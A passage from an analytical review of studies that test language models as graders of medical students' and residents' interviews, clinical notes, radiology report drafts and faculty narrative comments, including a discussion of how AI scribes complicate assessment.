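| Gao and colleagues | 92 students, one interview each | DeepSeek-V3 | One faculty rater per student | ICC 0.51 |
| Nolan and Burke | 12 students, one interview each | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro | One physician | Kappa 0.89 for history, 0.62 and 0.64 for diagnosis and plan |
| Bonzi and colleagues | 67 student dialogues | GPT-4o-mini | Student evaluators | ICC 0.41 overall, 0.85 on simpler stations |

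ChatGPT-4 and GPT-4o performed well, while the newer GPT-5.2 performed worst. The differences therefore probably depend more on what the researchers asked the models to score, and what they compared the scores with, than on the models' age.

### Asking a question and asking it well

Models tend to agree with people more closely about whether something happened than about how good it was. Gao and colleagues found this when they compared information gathering with communication. An older benchmark, *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025), tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 10 student interviews with the Master Interview Rating Scale. The models did better on items that described concrete behavior than on items that called for finer judgment. On average, they matched the experts' score exactly on 27% to 44%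 of items and came within one point on 67% to 87%. The second range is less impressive than it looks, because on a five-point scale a rater who always answers 3 is within one point of every score except 1 and 5.

The rubric's format doesn't fully explain the differences in agreement. Both parts of the rubric that Nolan and Burke used were present-or-absent checklists, yet agreement was much lower for the diagnosis and plan. It is usually clear from the transcript whether a student asked about allergies, but scoring whether the student "explained" a diagnosis requires a judgment about how much explanation counts, even though the checklist records only a yes or no.

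People also find communication harder to score. In the Beijing study, differences in strictness between faculty raters accounted for 23% of the unexplained variation in information-gathering scores and 52% in communication scores. DeepSeek-V3's lower agreement with faculty on communication (0.29) is therefore partly due to disagreement among the faculty, not just the model's own errors.

Checklists can miss how a resident conducts an interview. Nolan and Burke, for example, assessed only whether students obtained the information. A resident who rushed through all 55 history items while the patient tried to mention something else could get full marks. If a program switched to checklists because models score them well, its scores would be more reliable but would measure a narrower skill.

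### Does a model read the rubric too literally?

Hirosawa and colleagues suspect that their models applied the exact wording of the rubric while the educators made allowances. For management, an appropriate but unspecific plan earns a 3, and a few specific, well-prioritized plans earn a 5. If a first-year resident names the right tests in one short sentence, a 3 is defensible under that wording. But an educator may give a 5 if the resident has covered the dangerous possibilities and would be safe with supervision.

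The researchers re-examined three transcripts, and two fit this explanation. In both, the resident's plan was brief, the educators thought it dealt properly with the life-threatening conditions, and the models gave lower scores. But the researchers picked these examples afterwards, and the other results are mixed. If explicit wording were the main cause, the gap between models and educators should be largest where the rubric describes the content of a good answer. The gap is large for management and clinical reasoning, but GPT-5.2 also scored 1.55 points below the educators on physical examination, where the upper levels describe only how much supervision the resident needs. Longer transcripts also had larger gaps, but they should have had smaller ones if the models were mainly lowering scores for brevity.

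The researchers asked the models only for scores, so nobody can check what those scores were based on. A better test would have each model quote the transcript line it based its score on. It would then add "as expected of a first-year resident" to the rubric to see whether the gap closes. If the gap closed, the problem would be that the rubric left out a standard the educators were applying from memory.

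### What calibration can fix

Calibration can mean giving the model scored examples, or adjusting the prompt until its scores on past interviews match the faculty's. Gao and colleagues adjusted the prompt using 15 interviews from the previous year, checked it on another 30, and then froze it. With the new students, the model's average was only 1.26 points below the faculty's, but the ICC was still 0.51. Calibration seems to have set the model's general strictness without making it agree closely with the faculty about individual students.

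A model doesn't always need calibration for its average score to be close to physicians'. In the Juntendo study, o1 Pro averaged 52.1 and the physicians 53.7, although the researchers describe calibrating only the physicians.

The evidence that scored examples help is weaker. Geathers and colleagues gave their models up to five example statements for each item, with scores or justifications, and found no overall improvement. Asking the models to extract relevant excerpts first and then score only those made the results worse. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may use examples better. The examples were also isolated statements. A complete interview that local faculty had scored, with reasons, would give a model more information, but none of these researchers tested that on residents.

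### A small error can produce a low ICC

Nearly all the Beijing students did well, with a median score of 94 from faculty and 93 from the model. The standard deviation of the faculty scores was only 3.4 points. Because the scores were so close together, the ICC was only 0.51, even though the model's scores were off by an average of just 3.1 points out of 100. On the first urology case, the model's scores were 14 points too high on average, but the ICC was 0.70 because the residents' scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Comparing the ICCs alone would therefore favor the less accurate scoring.

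Gao and colleagues estimate that the ICC would have been about 0.72 in a group with a more normal spread of ability. This is plausible, but it assumes the model would be as accurate with weak students, and the study included very few of them.

The few lowest-scoring students matter most to a program, and here the paper seems to contradict itself. The researchers write that the model was relatively generous to these students, but their numbers suggest it was harsher. The lowest model score was 77, compared with 84 for faculty, and faculty scores exceeded the model's by a wider margin as scores fell. The difference matters because a generous model will miss weak students, while a harsh one will send too many of them for extra help, an error that a short conversation with a supervisor can correct.

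### When the graders changed and the model didn't

The best evidence that the human standard affects the result comes from *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment* (2024). Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues asked several models whether the student in each of 2,027 recorded examinations at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas had summarized the patient's medical history. GPT-4's kappa with the original human graders was 0.42 for the 2019 examinations, 0.56 for 2020, 0.87 for 2021 and 0.88 for 2022, although the model and the question stayed the same.

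The low figure for 2019 could partly reflect how the scores were distributed, since 89% of students received full credit that year and kappa tends to fall when one category dominates. That can't explain the jump between 2020 and 2021, because about 70% received full credit in both years. The recordings don't seem to have become easier to score either, since four models agreed unanimously on 86% of them in each of those two years. Shakur and colleagues conclude that the human grading process most likely changed, which seems the best explanation. Their headline kappa of 0.88 leaves out the two earlier years, which is reasonable if the old grades were poor. But in that case, a program whose own grading resembles the 2019 process could test an excellent model and reject it.

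A better human standard can also make communication look easier to score. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with five sources of human ratings for recorded conversations about advanced cancer. The raters judged whether the clinician empowered the patient, was explicit and showed empathy. GPT-5.4 had an ICC of 0.75 with the average human rating, while each human source had an ICC between 0.60 and 0.78 with the average of the others. GPT-5.4 worked only from transcripts, whereas the human raters had either watched the video or played the patient.

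Some of the difference between this 0.75 and the 0.29 in Beijing comes from averaging several raters, and some from rescaling each human rater's scores to a common range, which removes much of the difference between strict and lenient raters. The researchers also chose GPT-5.4 from ten model configurations using the same recordings, which slightly inflates its result. But an older model, GPT-4.1, correlated with the human average at 0.77, and GPT-5.4 at 0.76. If newer models no longer match these raters any better than older ones, much of the remaining disagreement may come from the raters or from what the transcript leaves out.

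### Surgical oral-board cases

Oral board examinations test a different kind of conversation, in which examiners question a surgeon about managing a case. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders*, Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) had six models and three senior surgeons grade answers to three cases (hernia, bowel obstruction and appendicitis). The same six models had given the answers, so the study is about how graders behave and offers no direct evidence about residents.

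Each grader gave every performance one global score from 0 to 3. On average, the AI graders and the surgeons were about equally strict, but they disagreed about who had done well. Particular graders favoring particular examinees accounted for 36% of the variation in scores, while overall differences between examinees accounted for only 11%.

The researchers emphasize that the AI graders were more consistent as a panel than the surgeons, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.70. But alpha rises with the number of graders, and 0.70 for six implies only about 0.28 for one. The surgeons' alpha was −0.92, so they tended to rank the examinees in opposing orders. There were only three surgeons and no calibration session, so that figure could easily change if the study were repeated.

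Pairs of AI graders agreed on pass/fail decisions 62% of the time, and pairs of surgeons 52%. The paper defines a pass as a 2 or a 3, but the graders gave too few failing scores to account for the reported number of disagreements, so these percentages probably count only a 3 as a pass. If so, chance alone would produce about 52% agreement, which means the surgeons did no better than chance and the AI graders only a little better. A single AI grader would be a poor replacement for a single surgeon here, mainly because neither scores reliably.

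### The case for replacing the human rater

The Juntendo study tested whether AI scoring could replace human scoring and concluded that it may, at least for transcripts of simulated interviews. The case for replacement is stronger than the comparison of repeat runs suggests. A physician took about 10 minutes to score a transcript, and GPT-5 Pro took a little over three. Nobody has to watch the model work, so using it would save the physician's full 10 minutes, not just the difference that the study counts. For the 35 physician scores, full replacement would have saved all of the roughly six hours spent, minus the time to set up and check the system.

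Consistency matters too. The two educators in the Hirosawa study were more than a point apart on a six-point scale, so a resident assessed by only one of them could have scored much higher or lower with the other. A single model would at least apply much the same standard to everyone on a given case. Gao and colleagues sensibly propose that a model can substitute for a human rater if its scores fall within the range of acceptable human variation. GPT-5.4 passed a similar test for communication, but only after the rescaling.

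This is a good argument when the interviews are for practice. Most of those would otherwise go unscored, and a checklist of missed questions doesn't need an ICC of 0.9 to be useful. The Juntendo researchers want to keep human raters for high-stakes decisions and have faculty audit a random sample of the rest.

The argument is weaker for an examination that residents can fail. When one model scores many stations, its errors may not cancel out as the errors of different examiners partly do. The urology results also suggest that a model's strictness can shift by 16 points from one case to the next. A program that replaced its examiners with a model would have to set a new pass mark for each case from the model's scores, and a clinician would still need to read the transcripts of residents who scored close to that mark.

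## Can a model judge the reasoning in residents' notes and reports?

A language model can recognize fairly well whether a resident's note contains a ranked list of possible diagnoses, or whether a senior radiologist added a finding to a resident's report. There is much less evidence that it can judge whether the reasoning is sound. Notes are easier to assess than interviews in one respect, because the model reads exactly what the resident wrote, without transcription errors. But this helps only if the resident wrote the note, and AI software now drafts many of them.

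### Admission notes at two hospitals

In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (2025), Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues trained models to score the admission notes of internal medicine residents at New York University (NYU) and the University of Cincinnati. In the assessment section of these notes, residents list what could be wrong with the patient (the differential diagnosis) and argue for the most likely explanation. The researchers developed their models on 1,150 notes from 2020 and 2021, then tested the best ones on 247 notes from the second half of 2023.

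The human raters used Revised-IDEA, a rubric with four parts: a summary that interprets the case, the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the explanation of the alternatives. The differential earns 0, 1 or 2 points, with 2 for a ranked list of specific diagnoses. A category such as "cardiac" doesn't count as a diagnosis. Early tests suggested that the models would struggle to separate the two kinds of explanation, so the researchers merged them into one score, also from 0 to 2. They left out the interpretive summary, which they considered too complex for the technology. This omission matters because the summary is where a resident has to pull the whole case together.

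Raters agreed well (ICCs of 0.77 to 0.84) on the notes that more than one of them scored, but there were only 76 of these at NYU and 20 at Cincinnati. A single rater scored each of the others, so for most notes the models learned from one person's judgment.

These were trained models, not prompted chatbots. NYU had built one, NYUTron, from 7.25 million of its own clinical notes. The other, GatorTron, is openly available. Both are very small by today's standards, and they return a score without reasons.

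### What an AUROC of 0.87 means

Schaye and colleagues report most of their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model rates a random note that deserves the lowest differential score as more likely to deserve it than a random note that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the model had to pick out | Model and hospital | AUROC in development | AUROC on new notes |
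|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest differential score | NYUTron, NYU | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Middle differential score | NYUTron, NYU | 0.57 | Dropped |
| Highest differential score | NYUTron, NYU | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Highest explanation score | NYUTron, NYU | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Highest explanation score | GatorTron, Cincinnati | 0.72 | 0.75 |

An AUROC measures only how well a model ranks notes. To give residents feedback, a program must also choose a cut-off, which will misclassify some notes. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for notes that should be flagged and notes that shouldn't, an AUROC of 0.87 allows a cut-off that classifies about 79% of each group correctly. Of the 155 new notes at NYU, 55 deserved the lowest differential score. The model would correctly flag about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 21 of the other 100. With an AUROC of 0.75, the figure for explanations at Cincinnati,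 a model would misclassify roughly a third of the notes.

In development, the model for the middle differential score did barely better than guessing, probably because notes that deserve a 1 resemble both those that deserve a 0 and those that deserve a 2. The researchers therefore used the models for the lowest and highest scores instead. A note gets a 0 if the model for the lowest score classifies it as a 0. If not, it gets a 2 if the model for the highest score classifies it as a 2, and a 1 otherwise. In development, 79% of the notes that NYUTron labeled as a 1 this way deserved the label. But notes that the two models fail to recognize as a 0 or a 2 also get a 1, so a resident who receives a 1 may have written an excellent differential.

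At Cincinnati, a simpler system beat GatorTron on the differential score. It identified the diagnoses and any language that ranked them, then applied a fixed rule that gave a 0 for fewer than two diagnoses, a 2 for two diagnoses with an explicit ranking, and a 1 for anything else. On new notes, its F1 scores, which balance false alarms against misses and have a maximum of 1, were 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80 for the three levels.

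Since counting diagnoses and looking for ranking words comes close to the raters' judgment, the score mostly reflects whether the resident wrote the differential in the expected form. A resident who ranks two wrong diagnoses gets full marks under the rule. The score is still useful, because a supervisor can't correct reasoning that a resident never wrote down. But it measures how residents document their reasoning, and a program shouldn't treat it as a measure of diagnostic skill.

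Schaye and colleagues intend the models for formative feedback only. They argue that an AUROC above 0.70 is acceptable when little is at stake, and that summative assessment would need a higher standard. Another reason to limit the models to formative feedback is that they don't explain their scores, so a resident who disputes a low score has no reasoning to examine.

### What happened when NYU showed residents their scores

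NYU had already tried giving residents this kind of feedback with an earlier model, which could only label a note as high or low quality. *Increasing Feedback on Residents’ Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning* (Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot with 12 residents between April and June 2021. Halfway through a two-week block of night shifts, each resident received an email that explained what a good note contains and introduced a dashboard of their own results. They could then write an improvement plan.

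Note quality did not change significantly. About 70% of the residents opened the dashboard at least once, and those who opened it more often tended to improve more (correlation 0.70). With 12 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9. The residents who kept checking their scores may also have been trying hardest to improve, so the correlation is poor evidence that the dashboard helped.

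The residents' complaint that they wanted specific feedback, not a label of high or low, is more informative. NYU then built a second dashboard so that faculty could see residents' results, and planned to train faculty to use it. The pilot ended before the training, so it provides no evidence about whether faculty involvement makes a difference.

The 2025 models were partly a response to the request for detail, and both hospitals planned dashboards that show each resident's percentage of top-scoring notes over time. Those trends will need careful interpretation. At NYU, 62% of notes in the 2020–2021 set had the top differential score, compared with 35% in the 2023 set. Residents may have become worse at documenting their reasoning, the raters may have become stricter, or the notes may have come from a different mix of patients. A resident whose percentage fell would also have difficulty telling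 why.

No follow-up from 2026 appears to have repeated this work with a current general-purpose model. Such a model could quote the sentence behind each score and might score the interpretive summary adequately, which would fix two of the main weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence based assessment of clinical reasoning documentation* (2025), also from the NYU group, used automated scores to examine how the learning environment affects residents' notes. Random scoring errors matter less here than in feedback to one person, because they largely cancel out when scores are averaged over many notes.

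### Radiology comes with its own answer key

A radiology resident drafts a report on a scan, and an attending radiologist, the senior doctor responsible for the case, corrects it before it becomes final. Every case therefore produces a draft and a corrected report, which a model can compare without access to the scan.

Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, had GPT-4o summarize the differences in 5,000 pairs of breast imaging reports from NYU. They then gave it all the summaries at once and asked for the most common errors. These were vague descriptions (35%), inconsistent terminology (32%) and missing key findings (28%). GPT-4o produced these percentages itself, so they are better treated as a rough guide to what to look for than as error rates.

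The researchers tested GPT-4o's accuracy only on a separate set of 100 pairs, not the 5,000. Four attendings and four residents read these 100 pairs independently. The readers and GPT-4o answered three yes-or-no questions about each pair: whether the findings differed between the two reports, whether the resident omitted or misused standard descriptive terms, and whether the resident's final BI-RADS category fit the resident's own description. BI-RADS, the standard system for breast imaging, runs from 0 (needs more imaging) to 6 (cancer already proven).

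One example from the prompt shows why the comparison is useful. The attending noted a possible distortion in the right breast and asked for more images. The resident's draft didn't mention the distortion, called the examination benign and recommended that the patient return in a year.

GPT-4o agreed with the majority of attendings on 90.5% of pairs for findings (kappa 0.79), 78.3% for descriptions (kappa 0.55) and 90.4% for the final category (kappa 0.62). The 90.4% overstates the model's skill, because the attendings saw an unsupported category in only about 15% of cases, so a model that never flagged an unsupported category would have scored about 85%. The comparison also excludes the 5 to 8 pairs per question on which the attendings split evenly, which were presumably among the hardest.

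The human readers disagreed too. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, was 0.77 for findings, 0.60 for descriptions and 0.57 for the final category. When the researchers replaced each reader in turn with GPT-4o, alpha barely changed, with average changes between −0.013 and 0.002. This is weaker evidence than it appears that GPT-4o agrees with the readers as well as they agree with each other. Eight readers form 28 pairs, and replacing one reader changes only seven of them, so alpha could stay almost the same even if GPT-4o agreed with the others noticeably less than a typical reader did.

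Readers rated the feedback helpful in 87% of evaluations, and residents were slightly more positive than attendings. Readers who commented on GPT-4o's answers usually complained that the answer was wrong, and some objected that it treated a difference in style as an error. This is hard to avoid with 18 teaching attendings, because some describe the size and position of every cyst, while others write "benign cysts in both breasts". A resident could lose marks just for working with a different attending from the day before.

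### Spotting an added finding is easier than spotting a changed interpretation

In a Japanese study, *Evaluation of radiology residents’ reporting skills using large language models*, Atsukawa, Tatekawa and colleagues (2025) asked models to separate corrections of fact from corrections of judgment. From 7,376 CT and MRI reports by nine first-year residents, they used 100 to compare three models with two radiologists and another 900 to track the residents' progress. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the radiologists.

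| What the senior radiologist changed | Kappa between the two radiologists | Kappa between GPT-4o and each radiologist | Reports with this change, first and last three months of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a missed abnormal finding | 0.90 | 0.72, 0.70 | 61%, 46% |
| Deleted a finding | 0.93 | 0.67, 0.67 | 29%, 20% |
| Added a relevant negative finding | 0.90 | 0.40, 0.43 | 44%, 32% |
| Corrected the wording | 0.92 | 0.41, 0.42 | 42%, 33% |
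| Corrected the interpretation or diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.29, 0.43 | 13%, 8% |
| Added a test or treatment | 1.00 | 0.74, 0.74 | 5%, 5% |

The fifth row is the most relevant to reasoning, and GPT-4o did worst there. Disagreement between faculty can't explain this result, as it can many other poor results in this field, because the two radiologists reached a kappa of 0.84. Their software helped them by highlighting the changed lines in color, but the task was still possible, and GPT-4o often failed at it.

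The other two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, did so badly on some measures that the results are hard to trust. Claude 3 Opus had a kappa of about −0.2 for spotting a missed finding, which is worse than chance, even though the task is a fairly simple comparison of two texts. The researchers supplied the reports as spreadsheet files, and a model that mixed up the rows would produce numbers like these. All three models are from 2024, so the ranking has little value now.

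The final column shows that senior radiologists corrected residents less often by the end of the year. A year of ordinary training might produce this improvement. It isn't evidence that feedback from a model helped, because Atsukawa and colleagues analyzed old reports and the residents never received such feedback. *Use of large language models for providing automated feedback* (Al-Mashhadani, Ajaz and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of seven studies, mistakenly lists them as having received it.

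The trend is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for missed findings, but an exact version of its test on nine residents can't give one below about 0.004. The analysis must have counted each resident more than once or used an approximation that doesn't suit so few people. The lack of a significant change in interpretation is just as uncertain, because GPT-4o's labels were least accurate there and such errors tend to hide real change.

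Both radiology studies treat the attending's report as correct, and neither checked it against the images. Even a perfect comparison of the texts would show only that the resident's report lacked a finding. The resident may have missed the distortion, or seen it and wrongly dismissed it as overlapping blood vessels. Those errors call for different teaching, so a supervisor would have to ask the resident which one it was.

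### Student notes in Texas and Florida

*Rubrics to Prompts* (Jamieson, 2024) describes the first successful live use of generative AI to grade the notes that medical students write after an OSCE station, at UT Southwestern in Dallas. Agreement with human graders was 89.7% (kappa 0.79), and the school estimated that grading took 91% less human effort.

A less careful setup at another school produced a very different result. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT Versus Human Proctors*, Thomas, Szalacha and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4 a rubric, one line of instructions and 127 student notes from a family medicine examination. On a 28-point scale, ChatGPT's average total was only one point higher than the physician's. But it gave honors to 93% of the notes, while the physician gave honors to 64%, and its scores explained less than 10% of the variation in the physician's scores.

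ChatGPT-4 had the most trouble with the treatment plan. It gave nearly everyone full marks, and awarded points for a request as vague as a "panel for blood disorders". Hirosawa and colleagues saw the opposite with GPT-5.2, which marked residents' management plans far more harshly than educators did. Management plans seem to be difficult for models to score, perhaps because a rubric can't list every reasonable plan. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a model could grade the history and examination while a physician grades the assessment and plan. The physician would then still grade the part that shows the most reasoning.

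### When the resident didn't write the note

All of these scoring systems rely on the words being the trainee's own. That no longer holds with an AI scribe, which records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the doctor to edit and sign.

Residents have strong reasons to use a scribe. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites an evaluation at five academic health centers in which clinicians who adopted one saved 13 minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled time, while residents saved 94 minutes.

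Suppose a program scores such a note and gives the differential a 2. The resident may have reasoned aloud during the visit while the scribe recorded it. Or the scribe may have supplied the diagnoses, and the resident either agreed after some thought or signed without reading closely. The text could be identical in all three cases, so the score no longer represents what the resident did, and the scoring step of the validity argument fails.

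This could easily happen under the Cincinnati rule, because a scribe that lists and ranks two diagnoses would earn full marks for any resident who used it. A program that introduced scribes might see its dashboard scores improve within weeks even if nobody's reasoning had changed. Schaye and colleagues used notes from 2020 to 2023, so their results may not apply to notes drafted by a scribe.

AI-drafted notes may impair residents' learning as well as the measurement of their reasoning. *AI Scribes*, a 2026 commentary, describes the clinical note as a "cognitive artifact", meaning that doctors work out what they think partly by writing it. Raka and colleagues add that people learn material better when they produce it than when they review it, and that they tend to check automated output too lightly. This argument is plausible but comes from general psychology, and Raka and colleagues found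 no study that measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI-drafted notes or whether their reasoning suffers.

The closest evidence comes from a study of students, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which 104 first-year students at Yale wrote a note after an examination with an actor. Then 47 of them saw an AI scribe's version and could revise their own. Scores for the assessment section hardly changed, averaging 79.3 out of 100 before and 78.7 after. The only notable change was a drop in the score for the patient's main complaint, probably because the scribe usually left out how long the symptoms had lasted.

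These results are reassuring, but few hospitals use scribes this way. The students had to think before they saw the scribe's version, whereas a resident with a scribe normally starts from the draft. After seeing the scribe's version, nine of the 12 lowest-scoring students improved and two-thirds of the highest-scoring group got worse. Some of this is regression to the mean. But if scribes do pull weak notes toward the average, they will hide the residents a program most needs to identify.

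### Ways to keep the evidence

The simplest remedy is for trainees to write their own assessment and plan before they see any AI draft, as Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026) recommend in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*. They also recommend that programs require some encounters without AI. One of the affiliations listed on the paper is Suki.AI, a company that sells AI scribes. For a program that scores notes, having residents write first is the best of the proposals, because it preserves text that is definitely the resident's. It also loses less of the time the scribe saves than a ban would, since the scribe can still draft the history.

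Several educators would delay residents' use of AI scribes until they have shown that they can write a good note alone. Chen, Leung and Bajra, in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, propose treating this as an entrustment decision. *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), which reports a pilot in the Johns Hopkins internal medicine residency, makes a similar recommendation and would also require residents to edit every draft. A delay protects the early evidence about a resident but not the evidence from later years, when the resident meets harder cases and the program still needs to know how they think.

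Raka and colleagues propose assessing editing as a separate skill. Trainees would correct AI-drafted notes containing planted errors, and faculty would record how many they caught. Trainees would also correct notes in which every fact is right but the emphasis is wrong, and explain their changes. Residents will need this skill, and the exercise has a known right answer, which most clinical assessment lacks. But a resident who is good at finding mistakes in someone else's differential may still struggle to build one from scratch, so Raka and colleagues would pair the exercise with regular "AI-off" writing.

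Shafazand and colleagues also want an audit trail of edits. This would at least show which sentences the resident changed, and a scoring system could ignore the rest. But it would not show whether the resident left a sentence unchanged because they had read it carefully and agreed with it or because they weren't paying attention.

*Ambient AI in Residency Training* (Rehman, 2026) suggests assessing whether residents can justify the differential and treatment plan in an AI-assisted note on their own. A supervisor could do this in a few minutes by asking why the second diagnosis on the list is less likely than the first. This questioning takes faculty time, which automated scoring was supposed to save, but a program could limit it to a sample of notes. No trial in residents has yet tested any of these remedies by comparing the resulting scores with an independent measure of the residents' reasoning.

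## Can a model turn faculty comments into competence ratings?

A model can turn comments into ratings that roughly follow a competency committee's, but there is little evidence that those ratings separate a strong first-year resident from a weak one. The ratings are based only on the comments, so they can't reflect anything faculty didn't notice or write down.

### Twenty-four family medicine residents

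The most direct test is *Evaluating the Agreement Between ChatGPT and the Clinical Competency Committee* (Partin, Dambro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected the comments that faculty wrote between July and December 2022 about all 24 residents in Penn State's family medicine program. The comments came from end-of-rotation evaluations and cards supervisors filled in after single shifts. The researchers replaced names and pronouns with an X.

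For each resident, the researchers opened a new chat with GPT-4o mini, which was free to use. They pasted in the official milestone descriptions for 11 of the specialty's 19 subcompetencies, the narrower skills that make up each area of competence, followed by the faculty comments on that resident. The prompt asked for a level from 1 to 5 on each subcompetency, with half levels allowed, and stated that a resident must show every behavior listed for a level to reach it. The researchers compared the model's ratings with the levels the committee had already reported to ACGME for the same half-year.

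Across all 24 residents and 11 subcompetencies, the correlation was 0.82 and the concordance coefficient was 0.56. The results look less consistent when separated by training year.

| | First year (9 residents) | Second year (7) | Third year (8) | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all subcompetencies | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Correlation, medical knowledge | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
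| Model minus committee, all subcompetencies | +1.15 levels | +0.45 | −0.01 | +0.56 |
| Model minus committee, communication | +1.50 levels | +0.71 | +0.19 | +0.83 |
| Average words of comments per resident | 557 | 518 | 340 | 473 |

The model rated first-year residents more than a full level higher than the committee did, on a scale where level 1 describes a beginner and level 4 is the target for graduation. A program that relied on these ratings could easily miss a first-year resident who was struggling.

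One likely reason is that faculty praise residents relative to their stage of training. A supervisor who calls a first-year resident's plan "excellent" usually means excellent for a first-year resident, and the committee knows that. The milestone descriptions don't adjust for stage, and the prompt didn't give the resident's year. By the third year, "excellent" and a high level mean much the same thing, which would explain why the gap disappears.

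Subtracting a constant from every rating wouldn't fix this. Taking off 0.56 would leave first-year residents about 0.6 of a level too high and third-year residents about 0.6 too low. A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the model's levels varied no more than two-thirds as much across residents as the committee's did.

### How much of the 0.82 is seniority?

Committees give senior residents higher levels, and comments about senior residents describe more senior work, such as leading a team or supervising an intern. The paper doesn't describe removing such clues. When training years are pooled, a model could therefore place residents in roughly the right order by inferring their year, rather than their skill, from the comments.

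Seniority probably isn't the whole explanation. The average of the three within-year correlations, weighted toward the larger groups, is about 0.67, so the comments do seem to contain some information the model can use to rate residents in the same year. But that average depends heavily on seven second-year residents. Without them it falls to about 0.46, with a confidence interval that includes zero. For the first-year residents alone, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

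A simple check would be to predict each resident's level from their year alone, then see whether adding the comments improves the prediction. In *NLP to Estimate Clinical Competency Committee Ratings*, Abbott's team made a similar comparison for surgical residents, testing predictions with and without information from the text of 594 end-of-rotation assessments. Such comparisons matter because text is often only one of several useful signals. The best model in *Utilizing Natural Language Processing of Narrative Feedback to Develop a Predictive Model*, a study of medical students, used word counts and faculty's category ratings as well as the content of the comments.

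Telling the model each resident's year might lower its first-year ratings, but it would also make it easier for the model to assign levels by year and ignore the comments. People may do this too. Faculty and residents in Stanford's anesthesiology program told Chemtob and colleagues that it was easy to equate training year with milestone level, whatever the resident's ability. If Penn State's committee did the same, part of the 0.82 would reflect two raters' reliance on seniority.

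### The committee had read the same comments

The committee's levels are also a poor independent standard, because committees set them partly from faculty comments, which builds some agreement into the design. If several supervisors overrated a charming resident, the model and the committee could both repeat the mistake, and this would count as agreement in the study.

Disagreement between the model and the committee is hard to interpret because the committee may have seen evidence that the model did not. According to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Internal Medicine Residency Assessments*, committees combine faculty assessments with peer assessments, direct observation and scores on in-service examinations. When Penn State's committee placed a first-year resident lower on medical knowledge than the model did, it may have been because of a poor examination score. The correlation of 0.02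 for medical knowledge could therefore mean that the comments lacked the relevant evidence, not that the model misread them.

A better standard would be ratings from faculty who had watched the residents themselves and had not seen the comments. An easier option is to have several faculty members assign levels from the same anonymous comments that the model receives. This would help show whether the model's errors came from misreading the comments or from gaps in them, though not whether the faculty's levels were right. If the faculty also rated the first-year residents a level too high, a better model would be unlikely to help.

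### What faculty leave out

Partin and colleagues gave the model an average of 473 words of comments per resident and asked for 11 ratings, which is about 43 words for each. The prompt required a level on every subcompetency and did not let the model answer that the comments contained too little evidence. A residency program that tries this should allow that answer and require the model to quote the comment behind each level.

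*Evaluating Resident Feedback Using a Large Language Model* (Ahmad, Armache and colleagues, 2025) shows how uneven the evidence can be. GPT-4o labeled 776 comments written from 2017 to 2021 about ear, nose and throat surgery residents at one US institution. The labels recorded which competencies each comment addressed and whether it was specific or suggested a correction. On a separate set of 60 comments, GPT-4o's labels had matched those of two faculty members 90% of the time.

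| Share of comments that | App for rating operations | Technical skills form | End-of-rotation evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed patient care | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| Addressed practice-based learning | 32% | 23% | 16% |
| Addressed professionalism | 1% | 6% | 40% |
| Addressed medical knowledge | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Addressed communication | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| Addressed work within the health system | 4% | 2% | 5% |
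| Suggested a correction | 71% | 44% | 24% |
| Were specific | 97% | 53% | 15% |

The smallest percentages are uncertain, since a labeler that errs 10% of the time can easily turn 1% into 3%, but the overall pattern is clear. If a resident has ten end-of-rotation comments, each with an independent 12% chance of mentioning communication, there is a 28% chance that none of them mentions it. The chance that none mentions work within the health system is about 60%. Partin and colleagues left health-system work and practice-based learning out of their test and chose the areas on which faculty commented most, so their results probably overstate how well a model could do with the full set of 19.

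A lack of comments may also help explain why communication had the lowest concordance at Penn State, at 0.38. Partin and colleagues suggest that faculty wrote little about how residents communicate, and add that programs have traditionally judged this skill by watching residents. But a lack of comments can't be the only reason for low concordance. End-of-rotation comments in the surgical data addressed professionalism more often than any other competency, yet its concordance at Penn State was only 0.46, compared with 0.66 for patient care.

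The tone of faculty comments may matter as much as what they cover. The model mostly erred by rating residents too highly on communication and professionalism, where the average gaps were 0.83 and 0.68 of a level. Anderson, Rowland and colleagues (2023) note in *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms* that earlier single-institution studies found both grades and comments skewed positive. Faculty can easily write "a pleasure to work with" about almost anyone, so a model that takes it as evidence of skilled communication will rate almost everyone highly. A committee member who has read hundreds of these forms knows to discount such praise.

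More text doesn't necessarily improve a model's ratings. The correlation was 0.85 for the 12 Penn State residents with the most text and 0.80 for the other 12, a difference far too small to be meaningful in groups of that size.

### Vague comments in other programs

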